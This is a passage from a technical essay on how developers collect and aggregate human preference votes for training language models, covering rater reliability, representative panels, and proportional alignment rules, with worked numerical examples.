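In their model, the developer must also fix part of the formula for β in advance, because the data alone cannot separate β from the reward. For example, the developer might set β = 1 for a reference group and estimate how far everyone else differs. If the 80% are the reference group in the necklace example, the result is the same as before. If the 20% are the reference group, the same votes put the long answer ahead by 1.0 and give the majority β = −1. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the choice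 of reference group determines which group's preference the learned reward follows.

Liu and colleagues mainly contribute a way to calculate confidence intervals for the learned rewards. A developer could use them to test whether one answer really scores higher than another, or to choose the answer whose reward has the highest lower bound. However, the intervals measure sampling error on the assumption that the model is correct. With 1,000 votes in the necklace example and the majority as the reference group, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.84 to 1.16. It would exclude the true average of 0.6, and more votes would only narrow it.

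### Opposite values or reversed skill?

The underlying problem is that each vote depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. For a member of the minority, the probability of choosing the short answer is

σ((−1) × 1) = σ(1 × (−1)) = 0.269

On the left, she shares the majority's reward but has reversed skill. On the right, she is as skilled as anyone else but has the opposite reward. Both explanations give the same probability to every vote she could cast, on this prompt and on any other where she opposes the majority, so more such votes cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity. A model with one shared reward excludes the second explanation, so it defaults to the first.

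Hosseini and colleagues prove that votes determine the rewards and trust values in their model, except that a constant could be added to every reward, or all the rewards and trust values could be reversed together. The theorem requires enough overlap between the pairs that different sources judge. It also assumes a shared reward, so it does not protect people whose reward differs.

### What could separate the two explanations?

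Questions with known answers are the most direct test, and crowdsourcing platforms often mix them into the work to check raters. If a skilled rater gets 73% of them right and a rater with reversed skill gets 27%, each correct answer multiplies the odds that a rater is skilled by 2.7, and each mistake divides them by 2.7. If the rater was equally likely to be either kind at the start, seven correct answers out of ten would put the odds that she is skilled at about 55 to 1.

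Such questions must have answers that don't depend on taste. Asking whether silver tarnishes can show that a rater knows something about jewellery. If the designers mark their favourite style as the "correct" answer, the question only measures agreement with them. The questions should also cover the same subject as the disputed votes, because skill varies by subject. Shejole and colleagues designed a method that works without these questions because, they note, the questions cost money and many projects have none.

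Asking a rater the same question again helps distinguish either of the two explanations from random clicking, using the repeat-agreement calculation given earlier. It doesn't distinguish the explanations from each other, because she would agree with herself 61% of the time under both.

A rater's votes across many prompts can help distinguish reversed skill, a tendency to pick the worse answer, from a difference in values. Reversed skill should show up everywhere, including on prompts where almost everyone agrees, such as a choice between a polite answer and gibberish. A difference in values should appear only where the relevant value is at stake. If a rater rejects gibberish as reliably as everyone else but always prefers the longer of two good answers, reversed skill is a poor explanation for her votes. Her votes still can't show whether her preference for length is a value or a bias.

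Some models try to remove specific biases that the developer lists in advance. FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues compare with their own method, assumes that a rater sometimes judges by an irrelevant feature, such as an answer's position on the screen, and estimates how strongly each rater responds to it. This makes sense for position, which nobody could reasonably value. But if the developer adds length to the list, the method will treat the minority's preference for long answers as a bias to remove.

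Separate rewards for different groups avoid the reversal because each group's votes raise the score of the answer it chose. The data fit both explanations equally well, so separate rewards don't prove that the minority is competent, but they stop the developer from assuming it isn't. Separate rewards need enough votes from each group. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes personalised models that need less data because raters with similar characteristics share parameters. The developer still has to choose whether to aim for the average reward, a different reward for each group or some other compromise. Liu and colleagues consider this choice the central challenge. If the developer averages the rewards, as Shirali and colleagues suggest, more consistent groups still get more weight.

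### Scoring raters against themselves

A developer may only want to know whether raters are paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking this with repeated questions instead of an expert's judgement. In their model, a rater considers a fraction η of the questions carefully and answers the rest by flipping a coin.

The usual check on a rater's reliability compares a sample of her votes with an expert's. This penalises dissent, sometimes severely. For example, the expert might always prefer the short answer, while the rater prefers the long one when she is paying attention and guesses when she isn't. If she pays attention to a fraction η of the questions, their agreement is (1 − η)/2, which falls as she takes more care. It would be 50% if she guessed on every question but only 10% if she considered 80% of them carefully.

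Under self-consistency monitoring, the developer gives her some questions twice and measures how often her two answers match:

chance of a match = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. The formula doesn't depend on which answer a rater prefers, so a consistent dissenter scores as well as an equally consistent member of the majority.

Expert checks also need a lot of data. On three of four preference datasets, *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 votes per rater to tell good work from bad with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions. These datasets contain many close calls, on which careful and careless raters vote similarly. For a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week, the expert might have to redo a large part of the work.

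Self-consistency often needs fewer checks, but the number depends heavily on δ. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of misclassifying either one. If careful raters never change their minds (δ = 0), 29 repeated questions are enough. With δ = 0.1, the two raters are expected to match their earlier answers 95% and 86% of the time, and the developer needs about 107 repeats. With δ = 0.2, the developer needs about 200. All three numbers exceed the 15 to 20 repeats per rater that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for measuring a dataset's overall noise.

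The method becomes impractical when individual preferences are weak. In the necklace example, even careful raters match their own answers only 61% of the time (δ = 0.79), so telling 100% care from 80% would take more than 5,000 repeats per rater. The developer can reduce δ by repeating questions on which most people have firm views, though an expert's check also works best on those questions.

The method can't detect consistent bias. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one gets a perfect score, as does a saboteur who always picks the worse answer. Someone who always clicks on the left also passes if the repeated question looks the same. The developer can catch this by swapping the positions of the answers, but swapping doesn't reveal a preference for length. The method misses all of these cases because it is based on a model in which careless raters answer at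 random.

The weaknesses of a consistency score matter more if pay depends on it. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding raters for matching their own earlier answers, and they show that pay that rises steadily with the match rate approaches the ideal contract faster than an all-or-nothing bonus does. But raters who learn how the scheme works could earn full pay with almost no effort by always choosing the longer answer. The scheme could also underpay conscientious raters who answer less consistently because they are torn between two answers or find the language difficult. Adding a few factual questions on which the longer answer is wrong would identify raters who take this shortcut, without penalising anyone for an unpopular preference.

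## Does recruiting a representative panel prevent one group from dominating?

A developer can try to control who the raters are instead of judging which ones are reliable. Recruiting them in proportion to the population prevents a group from dominating because too many of its members were hired. However, a majority can still win every disagreement, and a minority can still dominate if its members do most of the rating. The panel also can't choose an answer that the model never generates.

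### What a proportional panel guarantees

Suppose a developer draws raters at random from a population of N people, gives each of them the same number of comparisons and assigns the comparisons at random. If person i would choose answer A over answer B with probability pᵢ, then

expected share of votes for A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

The right side is the population average, so the pooled votes estimate it without sampling bias. This holds for every pair of answers, even if the developer doesn't know which groups exist or what they want.

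The estimate is right on average, but any single panel can be wrong. With 100 raters per pair, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If 51% of the population reliably prefer A and the rest reliably prefer B, B will win a majority on 38% of 100-person panels and 25% of 1,000-person panels.

Recruiters fill most real panels by quota rather than by random draw, so that the panel has the same share of women or of over-55s as the population. Quotas give the same guarantee as a random draw only if the people who sign up have the same preferences as others in their group. If 30% of people of every age and sex want a religious answer to a question about grief, but only 20% of the online raters in each group do, then only 20% of a panel with perfect quotas will want one.

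### Majorities and busy raters

If the same 51% of raters agree on every contested question and always vote reliably, their answer gets the higher reward every time. The gap in reward is only 0.04, but with a penalty of τ = 0.05, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the majority's answer 69% of the time. With τ = 0.01, that rises to 98%, leaving the other 49% of raters with their preferred answer only 2% of the time, even though they have their full share of the panel. If majorities shift from question to question, most raters sometimes get the answer they prefer, but proportional recruitment doesn't make majorities shift.

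Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how a panel's make-up affects which language model it chooses. They drew small panels from the 1,396 people who had scored answers from 21 models, let each panel pick the model with its highest average score, and checked how well that model suited various groups. In the American sample, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by representative panels. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but left non-white people worse off. The likely reason is that most of the sample was white, so a white panel measured the majority's taste with less noise.

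Even the most popular model was not the majority's favourite. When Americans saw its answer beside those of three other models, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The experiment chose among finished models and did not train a new one, so it shows only that choosing one model can't please everyone, however well the panel is recruited.

The guarantee also depends on equal work. If 30% of a panel do three times as many comparisons per person as the others, their share of the data is

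(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 56%

A group can dominate a representative panel if its members cast more votes than the other raters. Suppose 30% of the raters cast most of the votes. If they all want answer A and the other 70% all want B, A wins, even though the panel is proportional. This can happen even when all raters are equally consistent, and differences in consistency can tilt the result further. The developer can correct it by dividing the weight of each vote by the number of votes that rater cast, which brings A's share back to 30%, but this requires a record of who cast which vote. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 28 of the 115 raters supplied most of the comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The dataset doesn't link votes to raters, so outside researchers can't reweight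 them.

### How two large projects recruited people

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, in late 2023. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they ordered samples of about 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The samples were still somewhat skewed, and the researchers only partly corrected this. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each region a similar number of people.

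The participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% came from the UK or the US and only 4% from Asia outside the Middle East. About 65% were white, 59% had a university degree and 7% were 65 or older. All spoke English. Workloads were close to equal because the researchers asked everyone for six conversations.

However, participants chose their own topics, so the comparisons were not randomly assigned. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Black participants brought up climate change less often than white participants. So a panel can match the census overall even if the people who rate answers on a particular topic do not. This is not proportional representation, though one could defend it on the grounds that people should have more say over the subjects they ask about.

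In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected a larger dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers gave a recruitment company targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the mix of people who took part was far from those targets. A second round of recruitment aimed at the underrepresented groups narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

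Women made up only 30% of the Indian raters. Raters over 55 struggled with the rating software, and some needed help by live video call. Education was the hardest target to meet, partly because all raters had to read instructions and write explanations in English. In the American sample, 77% had finished a post-secondary degree. In France and Italy, where official data on ethnicity are scarce, the researchers used immigration status or nationality instead.

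To compensate, Zhang and colleagues selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. Its shares by age, gender and ethnicity are within 5 percentage points of the targets, except for the shares of over-55s in France and Italy, which are within 10. The subset is not balanced on education, and the researchers warn against treating it as fully representative.

Balancing the American raters by age, gender and ethnicity slightly widened the gap between left- and right-leaning raters. Among all the American raters, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning, compared with 34% and 15% in the balanced subset. The gap may reflect who uses chatbots, but matching on those three traits does not guarantee a match on political views.

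Workloads varied too. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. The median rater made 67 comparisons, close to the average of about 65, which suggests that the data did not come mostly from a few people. These figures don't show whether any group did more than its share, but users of the dataset can check because it links each vote to a rater.

### Raters can choose only from the answers on offer

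Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the best of those, and the dataset records a vote for a secular answer. Changing who is on the panel would not fix this, because any rater would have to choose from the same four replies.

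Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing people with models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region (and race in the United States). Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60 and chose among four answers to each. Three answers were selected to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

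The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on both scales by averaging over the answers they chose. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, while people were spread widely around the middle. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. People varied far more within each country than between countries.

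The main analysis exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. With four options, people with no preference would choose it 25% of the time, so many people liked what a model already gives them. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial share in every country still preferred survival values.

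Dropping those choices also makes people's scores noisy. If the two scales came up equally often, a typical American's score on each is based on about three choices. Someone who picked at random three times would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they would vary less even if people and models had the same underlying spread. But random choices average 0.5, so noise cannot explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

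That shared lean narrows raters' choices. When a model wrote four separate answers to one prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for all four answers at once and telling it that they should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

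They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. The researchers had GPT-4o simulate a rater who always picks the answer closest to one end of a scale, and tuned Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often a small Llama model tuned with direct preference optimization beat the untuned one on each value, so 50% means the tuning had no effect.

| Value that every rater wanted | Four answers from one model | Answers from several of 21 models | Answers varied on purpose |
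|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Even though the simulated raters were unanimous, they couldn't make the tuned model more traditional when choosing between ordinary answers from one model. Those answers were often so alike that the choice was arbitrary. Taking answers from 21 models, as in PRISM, helped only a little. The deliberately varied answers did better than both alternatives in 31 of the 32 combinations of model, tuning method and value.

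This is good evidence that a panel's preferences can be lost before anyone votes. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested it on only two scales of values. Which values count as diverse still depends on a language model. Varying the answers also changes how often each kind of answer appears in comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues found that this can change the winner under the Borda rule. If 80% of raters dislike the religious reply, offering it lets the other 20% vote for it, but they will still be outvoted.

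### Screening raters for agreement

Developers may also make a proportional panel unrepresentative by testing applicants. OpenAI chose its raters for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, and the resulting panel resembled no particular population. In a voluntary survey, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The percentages imply that only about 19 raters replied.

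An agreement test can strongly filter opinions. Suppose that 70% of applicants share the researchers' tastes and 30% have the opposite taste on a quarter of the questions. Everyone is equally careful and picks the answer they prefer 85% of the time. On a test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 75%, about 93% of the first group would pass but only 27% of the second. The minority would fall from 30% of applicants to 11% of the panel. Demographic quotas wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could fill each group's quota with members who agree with its researchers.

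Meta took a different approach with Community Alignment, a public research dataset. It told raters to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. It tested attention with questions that had only one relevant answer out of four, which raters of any outlook could pass. In one, the request was for a school essay, and the irrelevant answers were a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Auditors also graded the reasons raters gave for their choices, and Meta removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks. Grading written explanations is riskier than testing attention, because it could exclude careful people who write poor English. Meta's account does not cover the raters behind its products.

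### Whom should the panel represent?

A panel can be proportional only to a chosen population. Zhang and colleagues used two such populations in the same paper. Their survey represented each country's adults, while their dataset aimed to match each country's users of generative AI. People over 55 make up 18% of the balanced American subset, which is close to their share of users but well below their share of American adults.

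One argument for representing users is that they have to live with the answers and are easy to reach. ChatGPT, for instance, asks its users to rate answers and sometimes to choose between two. But the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that users are probably younger and better educated than everyone else, and that the group narrows further because only some users choose to give feedback. A panel of users also perpetuates existing gaps in who uses the chatbot. If it serves older people badly, few of them will use it, and they will have little say in improving it.

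Representing all citizens, or everyone in the world, avoids this. But González Barman and colleagues doubt a panel could represent the world, because nobody knows enough about the relevant populations in every region. Someone would also have to decide which traits to match. Age, gender, ethnicity, class and nationality are the obvious candidates, though the YouGov results suggest nationality mattered little for everyday prompts.

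A third view is that the people most likely to be harmed or overlooked should get extra places on the panel. González Barman and colleagues draw on feminist philosophy of science, which holds that marginalised people can see problems that others miss. In their example, primatologists emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and noticed what females were doing. They suggest experimenting with panels that slightly over-represent marginalised groups, to find out how much this changes a model's behaviour. Under majority voting, over-representation would mostly affect close contests. If a group with 10% of the population wants A and 56% of everyone else wants B, A gets 49.6% of the vote. Doubling the group's share of the panel raises this to 55%. If 80% of everyone else wanted B, A would still lose after the doubling, with 36%.

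Others would favour choosing raters for their expertise. A random sample of citizens is a poor judge of medication doses, and González Barman and colleagues ask whether raters should meet some threshold of competence. They also ask whether a panel should include people whose ratings reflect an implicitly sexist outlook, and they think sexist or racist values should not guide the instructions given to raters. They propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit, since most governments have at least formally accepted it, but they admit its interpretation is disputed.

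These positions conflict less if the choice of panel depends on the question, as Coyne argues the role of raters should. But somebody must still sort the questions and write the instructions. González Barman and colleagues would have a second panel with a wide range of views write the instructions, but they concede that choosing its members raises the same difficulties.

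## Can a model's answers be made proportional to its raters' preferences?

A model's answers can be made partly proportional to its raters' preferences. A developer can spread probability over several answers, instead of tuning the model towards the highest-scoring one, so that each group of raters gets at least a minimum share. But the best-developed guarantee of this kind assumes that raters never make mistakes, and it weakens as the number of possible answers grows. On some questions, a model that mixes its answers is also worse than one that doesn't.

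Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a rule for spreading the probability across possible answers. (NLHF is Nash learning from human feedback.) They group together raters who rank the same answer first, even if those raters disagree about the rest. They also assume that each rater has a complete ranking of the possible answers and always votes by it.

### Two requirements

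Kim and colleagues call their first requirement population-proportional alignment. It compares how often the model gives each group's favourite answer with the group's share of the raters:

α = lowest value, over all groups, of (probability of the group's favourite ÷ the group's share of raters)

If α = 1, the answers are exactly proportional. If α = 0.5, every group's favourite appears at least half as often as it would under exact proportionality, and if α = 0, at least one group's favourite never appears. A method meets the requirement if α is above zero for every possible population.

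The second requirement, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. Whatever rankings its members report, the probability of their true favourite must stay within a limit that depends on their share w:

probability of the group's favourite ≤ γ × w + (1 − γ)

Here γ is a positive number that describes the method. With γ = 1, no group can raise the probability of its answer above its share of the raters. Smaller values give weaker protection, but a group still can't make its answer certain unless it includes every rater.

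Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty fail both requirements. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, both methods always give that answer, so α = 0.

It takes three answers to show that raters can manipulate RLHF by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of raters rank the answers 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. RLHF follows the Borda rule, as shown earlier, so answer 1 wins with a Borda score of 65% against 60% for answer 2. If the 45% falsely rank answer 1 last, its score drops to 42.5%, and the model goes from never giving answer 2 to always giving it.

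Nash learning is vulnerable to a different lie. Suppose that three groups make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the raters, and that each group splits evenly over the two answers it doesn't favour. If everyone answers honestly, Nash learning always gives the first group's answer. If everyone in the third group pretends to prefer the second answer to the first, each answer beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Nash learning then gives the third group's answer 94% of the time, up from 0%.

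### Picking one rater at random

A rule called random dictatorship meets both requirements. It picks one rater at random and gives that rater's favourite answer. Each answer's chance of being given exactly equals the share of raters who rank it first, and a group can't raise its favourite's chance by lying.

However, pairwise votes don't contain enough information to run it. Kim and colleagues compare two populations:

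| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/3 | none |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | none |
| 3, 2, 1 | none | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 2 to 3. Random dictatorship would choose answer 2 a third of the time in the first population and never in the second, but a developer who sees only the pooled votes can't tell which population cast them.

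The obstacle is the format of the data. If several raters see the same four answers and each picks the best, as in the YouGov survey described earlier, the developer can directly calculate the share of raters who chose each answer. This works only for those four answers, and measuring the shares accurately requires many raters per prompt.

### Using each answer's worst result

Kim and colleagues' rule needs only pairwise votes. For each answer, the developer finds its worst pairwise result, u, which is the lowest share of the vote it gets against any other answer. The model then gives answers in proportion to these figures:

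probability of answer i = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of answers. The reasoning is that people who rank an answer first vote for it in every comparison, so even its worst result can't be lower than their share of the raters. Each u is therefore a ceiling on the size of a group. Since no group is larger than its ceiling, dividing by the total gives a guarantee that the developer can calculate from the votes:

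α ≥ 1 / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

Suppose a model could give three replies to a user who has suffered a loss. Reply A draws on faith, B offers sympathy and C gives practical advice. 45% of raters rank them A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. A gets 45% of the vote against either alternative, so its worst result is 45%. B beats A with 55% and C with 80%, so its worst result is 55%. C's worst result is 20%, against B. These three worst results add up to 120%.

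| Reply | Raters who rank it first | Worst result | RLHF or Nash learning | Kim and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 0% | 37.5% |
| B | 35% | 55% | 100% | 45.8% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0% | 16.7% |

B has the highest Borda score and is also the Condorcet winner, so RLHF and Nash learning always choose B, even though 65% of raters would have preferred another answer. Under the new rule, A and C each appear at 0.83 times their supporters' share of the raters, so α = 0.83. B gets more than its share because the votes are consistent with up to 55% of raters ranking B first.

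The comparison makes RLHF look worse than it should because it omits the penalty developers normally use. With τ = 1 and a starting model that gives each reply equally often, RLHF would give A 27% of the time, B 51% and C 22%, for an α of 0.60. With only two answers, the same settings reproduce the vote shares exactly, as Kim and colleagues' rule does.

### A cap on domination

α is a floor under each group's share of the answers, but it also implies a ceiling. If a group makes up a share w of the raters, everyone else makes up 1 − w, and their favourites must together appear at least α(1 − w) of the time. That leaves at most

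largest possible probability of the group's favourite = 1 − α(1 − w)

For the 35% who favour B, the cap is 1 − 0.83 × 0.65 = 45.8%, which is exactly what B gets. For a group with 10% of the raters, the cap is 10% if α = 1, but 55% if α = 0.5 and 91% if α = 0.1. So the cap prevents a small group from dominating only when α is close to 1.

α measures how badly the worst-served group does, so a low α doesn't mean that some group dominates. If a model gave each of ten answers 10% of the time and half the raters had the same favourite, α would be only 0.2, even though no answer would be more common than any other. Finding out whether a group dominates requires looking at the probabilities themselves.

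### Mistakes count as preferences

The guarantee depends on raters always voting for the reply they prefer. If the 45% who favour A flip a coin on 40% of their comparisons, they choose the reply they prefer only 80% of the time. A's worst result then falls to 36%, while B's rises to 64% and C's to 29%. The rule now gives A 27.9% of the time, B 49.6% and C 22.5%.

The first group gets only 0.62 times its share, although the formula still gives a minimum of 0.78. That minimum no longer holds because the group makes up 45% of the raters, so A's worst result of 36% is no longer an upper limit on the group's size. If all raters flipped a coin equally often, the damage would be milder, and the probabilities would move towards an even split, with 36% for A, 40% for B and 24% for C.

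The rule still helps in the earlier example of a consistent 30% who outvoted an inconsistent 70%. The model would give the minority's answer 55% of the time, instead of 98% under RLHF with a weak penalty, but 55% is still nearly double the minority's share. Worse, the formula would give a perfect α of 1 when the true figure is 0.64, because with two answers the worst results always add up to 100%.

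Rater errors can also make the model give answers that nobody wants. If there is one good answer and 20 bad ones, and raters mistakenly pick a bad answer over the good one 5% of the time, each bad answer has a worst result of at most 5%. If all 20 reach 5%, the good answer appears only 0.95 / (0.95 + 20 × 0.05) = 49% of the time, even though every rater prefers it. RLHF would almost never give the bad ones. For language models, Kim and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should keep gibberish rare but can't filter out a bad answer that the starting model often gives.

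### Many answers, and copies of the same answer

Even with perfect raters, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of possible answers. Kim and colleagues prove this using a case where every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The votes give no reason to prefer any answer, so the safest policy is to give each one 1/M of the time. But the votes could also split evenly if half the raters ranked one answer first and the other half ranked it last. That answer's proportional share would be 50%, but the policy gives it only 1/M, so α is 2/M. With ten answers, the limit is 0.2. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers to most prompts, so the worst-case guarantee is close to zero.

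Most populations are less ambiguous than this. If only two answers have any supporters and everyone ranks the others below one of them, the rule can reach α = 1. The developer can also calculate the guarantee for the votes collected, but this check is only as reliable as the raters, as the example with mistakes shows.

The number of answers also matters because close copies of a reply can make the model give that kind of reply more often. Suppose the model adds a close copy of the faith-based reply A, and raters split evenly between the two. Each has a worst result of 45%, so the total rises from 120% to 165%. The model now gives one of the two faith-based replies 55% of the time, up from 37.5%, though no rater's views have changed. Having five nearly identical versions of C instead of one would raise practical advice from 17% to 50%.

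The formula still treats each copy as a separate answer with its own supporters, so every copy gets the guaranteed minimum. As with the Borda rule, the developer would have to correct for near-copies first.

### Only first choices count

Random dictatorship and Kim and colleagues' rule both aim to match raters' first choices. In the example of the three replies, 55% of raters like A least, but under Kim and colleagues' rule it still appears 37.5% of the time. On average, raters would see their favourite reply 36% of the time under that rule and their least favourite 28% of the time. If the model always gave B, they would see their favourite 35% of the time on average and their least favourite never.

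So the rule barely increases how often people get their first choice. It mainly changes who gets it. Raters who favour A or C now sometimes do, but every rater also sometimes gets a reply they dislike. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether people mind getting their second choice every time. Kim and colleagues say they hope to account for lower-ranked preferences in future work.

They also prove that no method can keep α above zero and always give a Condorcet winner. The proof needs only two answers. If 51% prefer the first, always giving it leaves the other 49% with nothing. As a compromise, they add a setting, λ, that shifts probability towards answers with better worst results:

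probability of answer i is proportional to uᵢ × exp(λ × uᵢ)

At λ = 0 this is the original rule. At λ = 10, B would appear 76% of the time, A 23% and C less than 1%. As λ grows further, the model gives B every time. The developer has to choose λ, and the votes don't determine which value is fair.

### How much can a group gain by lying?

Kim and colleagues prove that their rule meets the second requirement with γ = ½, so a group with share w can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2, or 55% for a 10% group. Their proof also contains a tighter limit, u / (u + 1 − w), where u is the worst result of the group's favourite when everyone is honest. This limit is at most 53% for a 10% group. If w and u are both at most 50%, the group can't get its favourite above 50%.

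A small group can come close to these limits without lying. If each of ten answers is the first choice of 10% of raters, and one of them is the second choice of everyone else, that answer beats each rival by 90% to 10%. The rule then gives it 50% of the time. The 10% who rank it first get this result because their favourite is the best compromise, not because they have special control over the model.

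Raters can still gain a little by lying. In the example of the three replies, the 20% who rank them C, B, A could claim to rank them C, A, B. This lowers B's worst result to 35%, and C's probability rises from 16.7% to 20%. Under Nash learning, the same lie would raise C from 0% to 30%, but it would also raise A, their least favourite, from 0% to 60%. According to Kim and colleagues, raters always do best under the proportional rule to name their true favourite, so they can gain only by lying about how they rank the rest. Their claim holds only if a group cares only about how often its favourite appears.

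### Tests on films and a small language model

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, using 100,000 simulated comparisons per run. The win rate in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the recommended film to a film picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
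| Proportional rule (λ = 0) | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality greatly reduced the quality of the recommendations, which were only modestly better than random ones. No film could have taken more than 26% of the recommendations, because the worst results averaged 18.9% and so added up to about 3.8, and 1/3.8 is about 26%. The cap alone, with an α of 0.49, would have allowed a film favoured by 5% of people to take up to 54%. The low α therefore comes from spreading the recommendations over many films, not from one group dominating them.

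Groups also gained less by misreporting their rankings under the new rule. With λ = 1, doing so raised the probability of a group's favourite film by an average of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.2 under Nash learning and 6.1 under RLHF. The rankings came from real people, but the simulated votes followed them without error, so the test did not cover the rule's main weakness.

The researchers then tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated raters ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of simulated raters wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. One of these tasks contrasted answers for a primary-school child with answers for a PhD student, and the other contrasted a friendly style with an unfriendly one. Here the win rate compares the tuned model with the untuned one. In the last column, the cap applies to a group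 with 10% of the raters in the colour task, and to the 80% majority in the other two.

| Task | Method | Win rate | α | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Proportional rule | 62% | 0.09 | 92% |
| Colour | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Expertise | Proportional rule | 76% | 0.14 | 97% |
| Expertise | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 0.13 | 97% |
| Style | Proportional rule | 84% | 0.50 | 90% |
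| Style | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 0.38 | 92% |

The high win rates suggest that the minority is the underserved side. If so, with only two groups, the cap is also the majority's actual share of the answers. The 20% who wanted PhD-level answers would then have got them about 2.9% of the time under the new rule, compared with 2.6% under direct preference optimization. For the 20% who wanted unfriendly answers, the figures would be 10% and 7.6%. These gains are small for a method that should, in theory, reach α = 1 when there are two answers.

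Kim and colleagues attribute the weak results on expertise and style partly to possible mistakes by GPT-4.1, which sorted the tuned model's answers into the two kinds. The starting model could also have affected the results, because the training penalised departures from it.

They present the colour task as confirmation that λ controls the trade-off between win rate and α. But α changed far more than the formula can explain. Setting λ to 0.0001 should change the relative probability of any two colours by at most 0.01%, yet α fell from 0.088 to 0.024. At λ = 1, the relative probabilities should change by at most a factor of 2.7, yet α fell almost 300-fold. Something else in the training must have caused most of the difference, perhaps variation between runs. The experiment shows that a developer can train a language model with this method, but not that the result is proportional.

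### Several rewards instead of one

Kim and colleagues change how the votes become probabilities. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead replace the single reward with a set of rewards, each standing for one coherent point of view, and give them weights that add up to 1. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 55% of raters prefer B to A, rewards with a combined weight of 55% must score B higher.

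The method needs several raters per pair of answers and the full split of their votes, so a developer who keeps only the majority's choice can't use it. It doesn't need demographic groups or a record of who cast which vote.

A small set of rewards can come close to calibration. Halpern and colleagues prove this by supposing that the developer draws k raters at random and copies each one's preferences into a reward. The average squared error is then at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards are enough to bring the typical error down to 10 percentage points. Small sets can miss minorities, though. If the developer drew eight raters at random, a group with 20% of the population would have a 17% chance of getting no reward, and a group with 5% would have a 66% chance.

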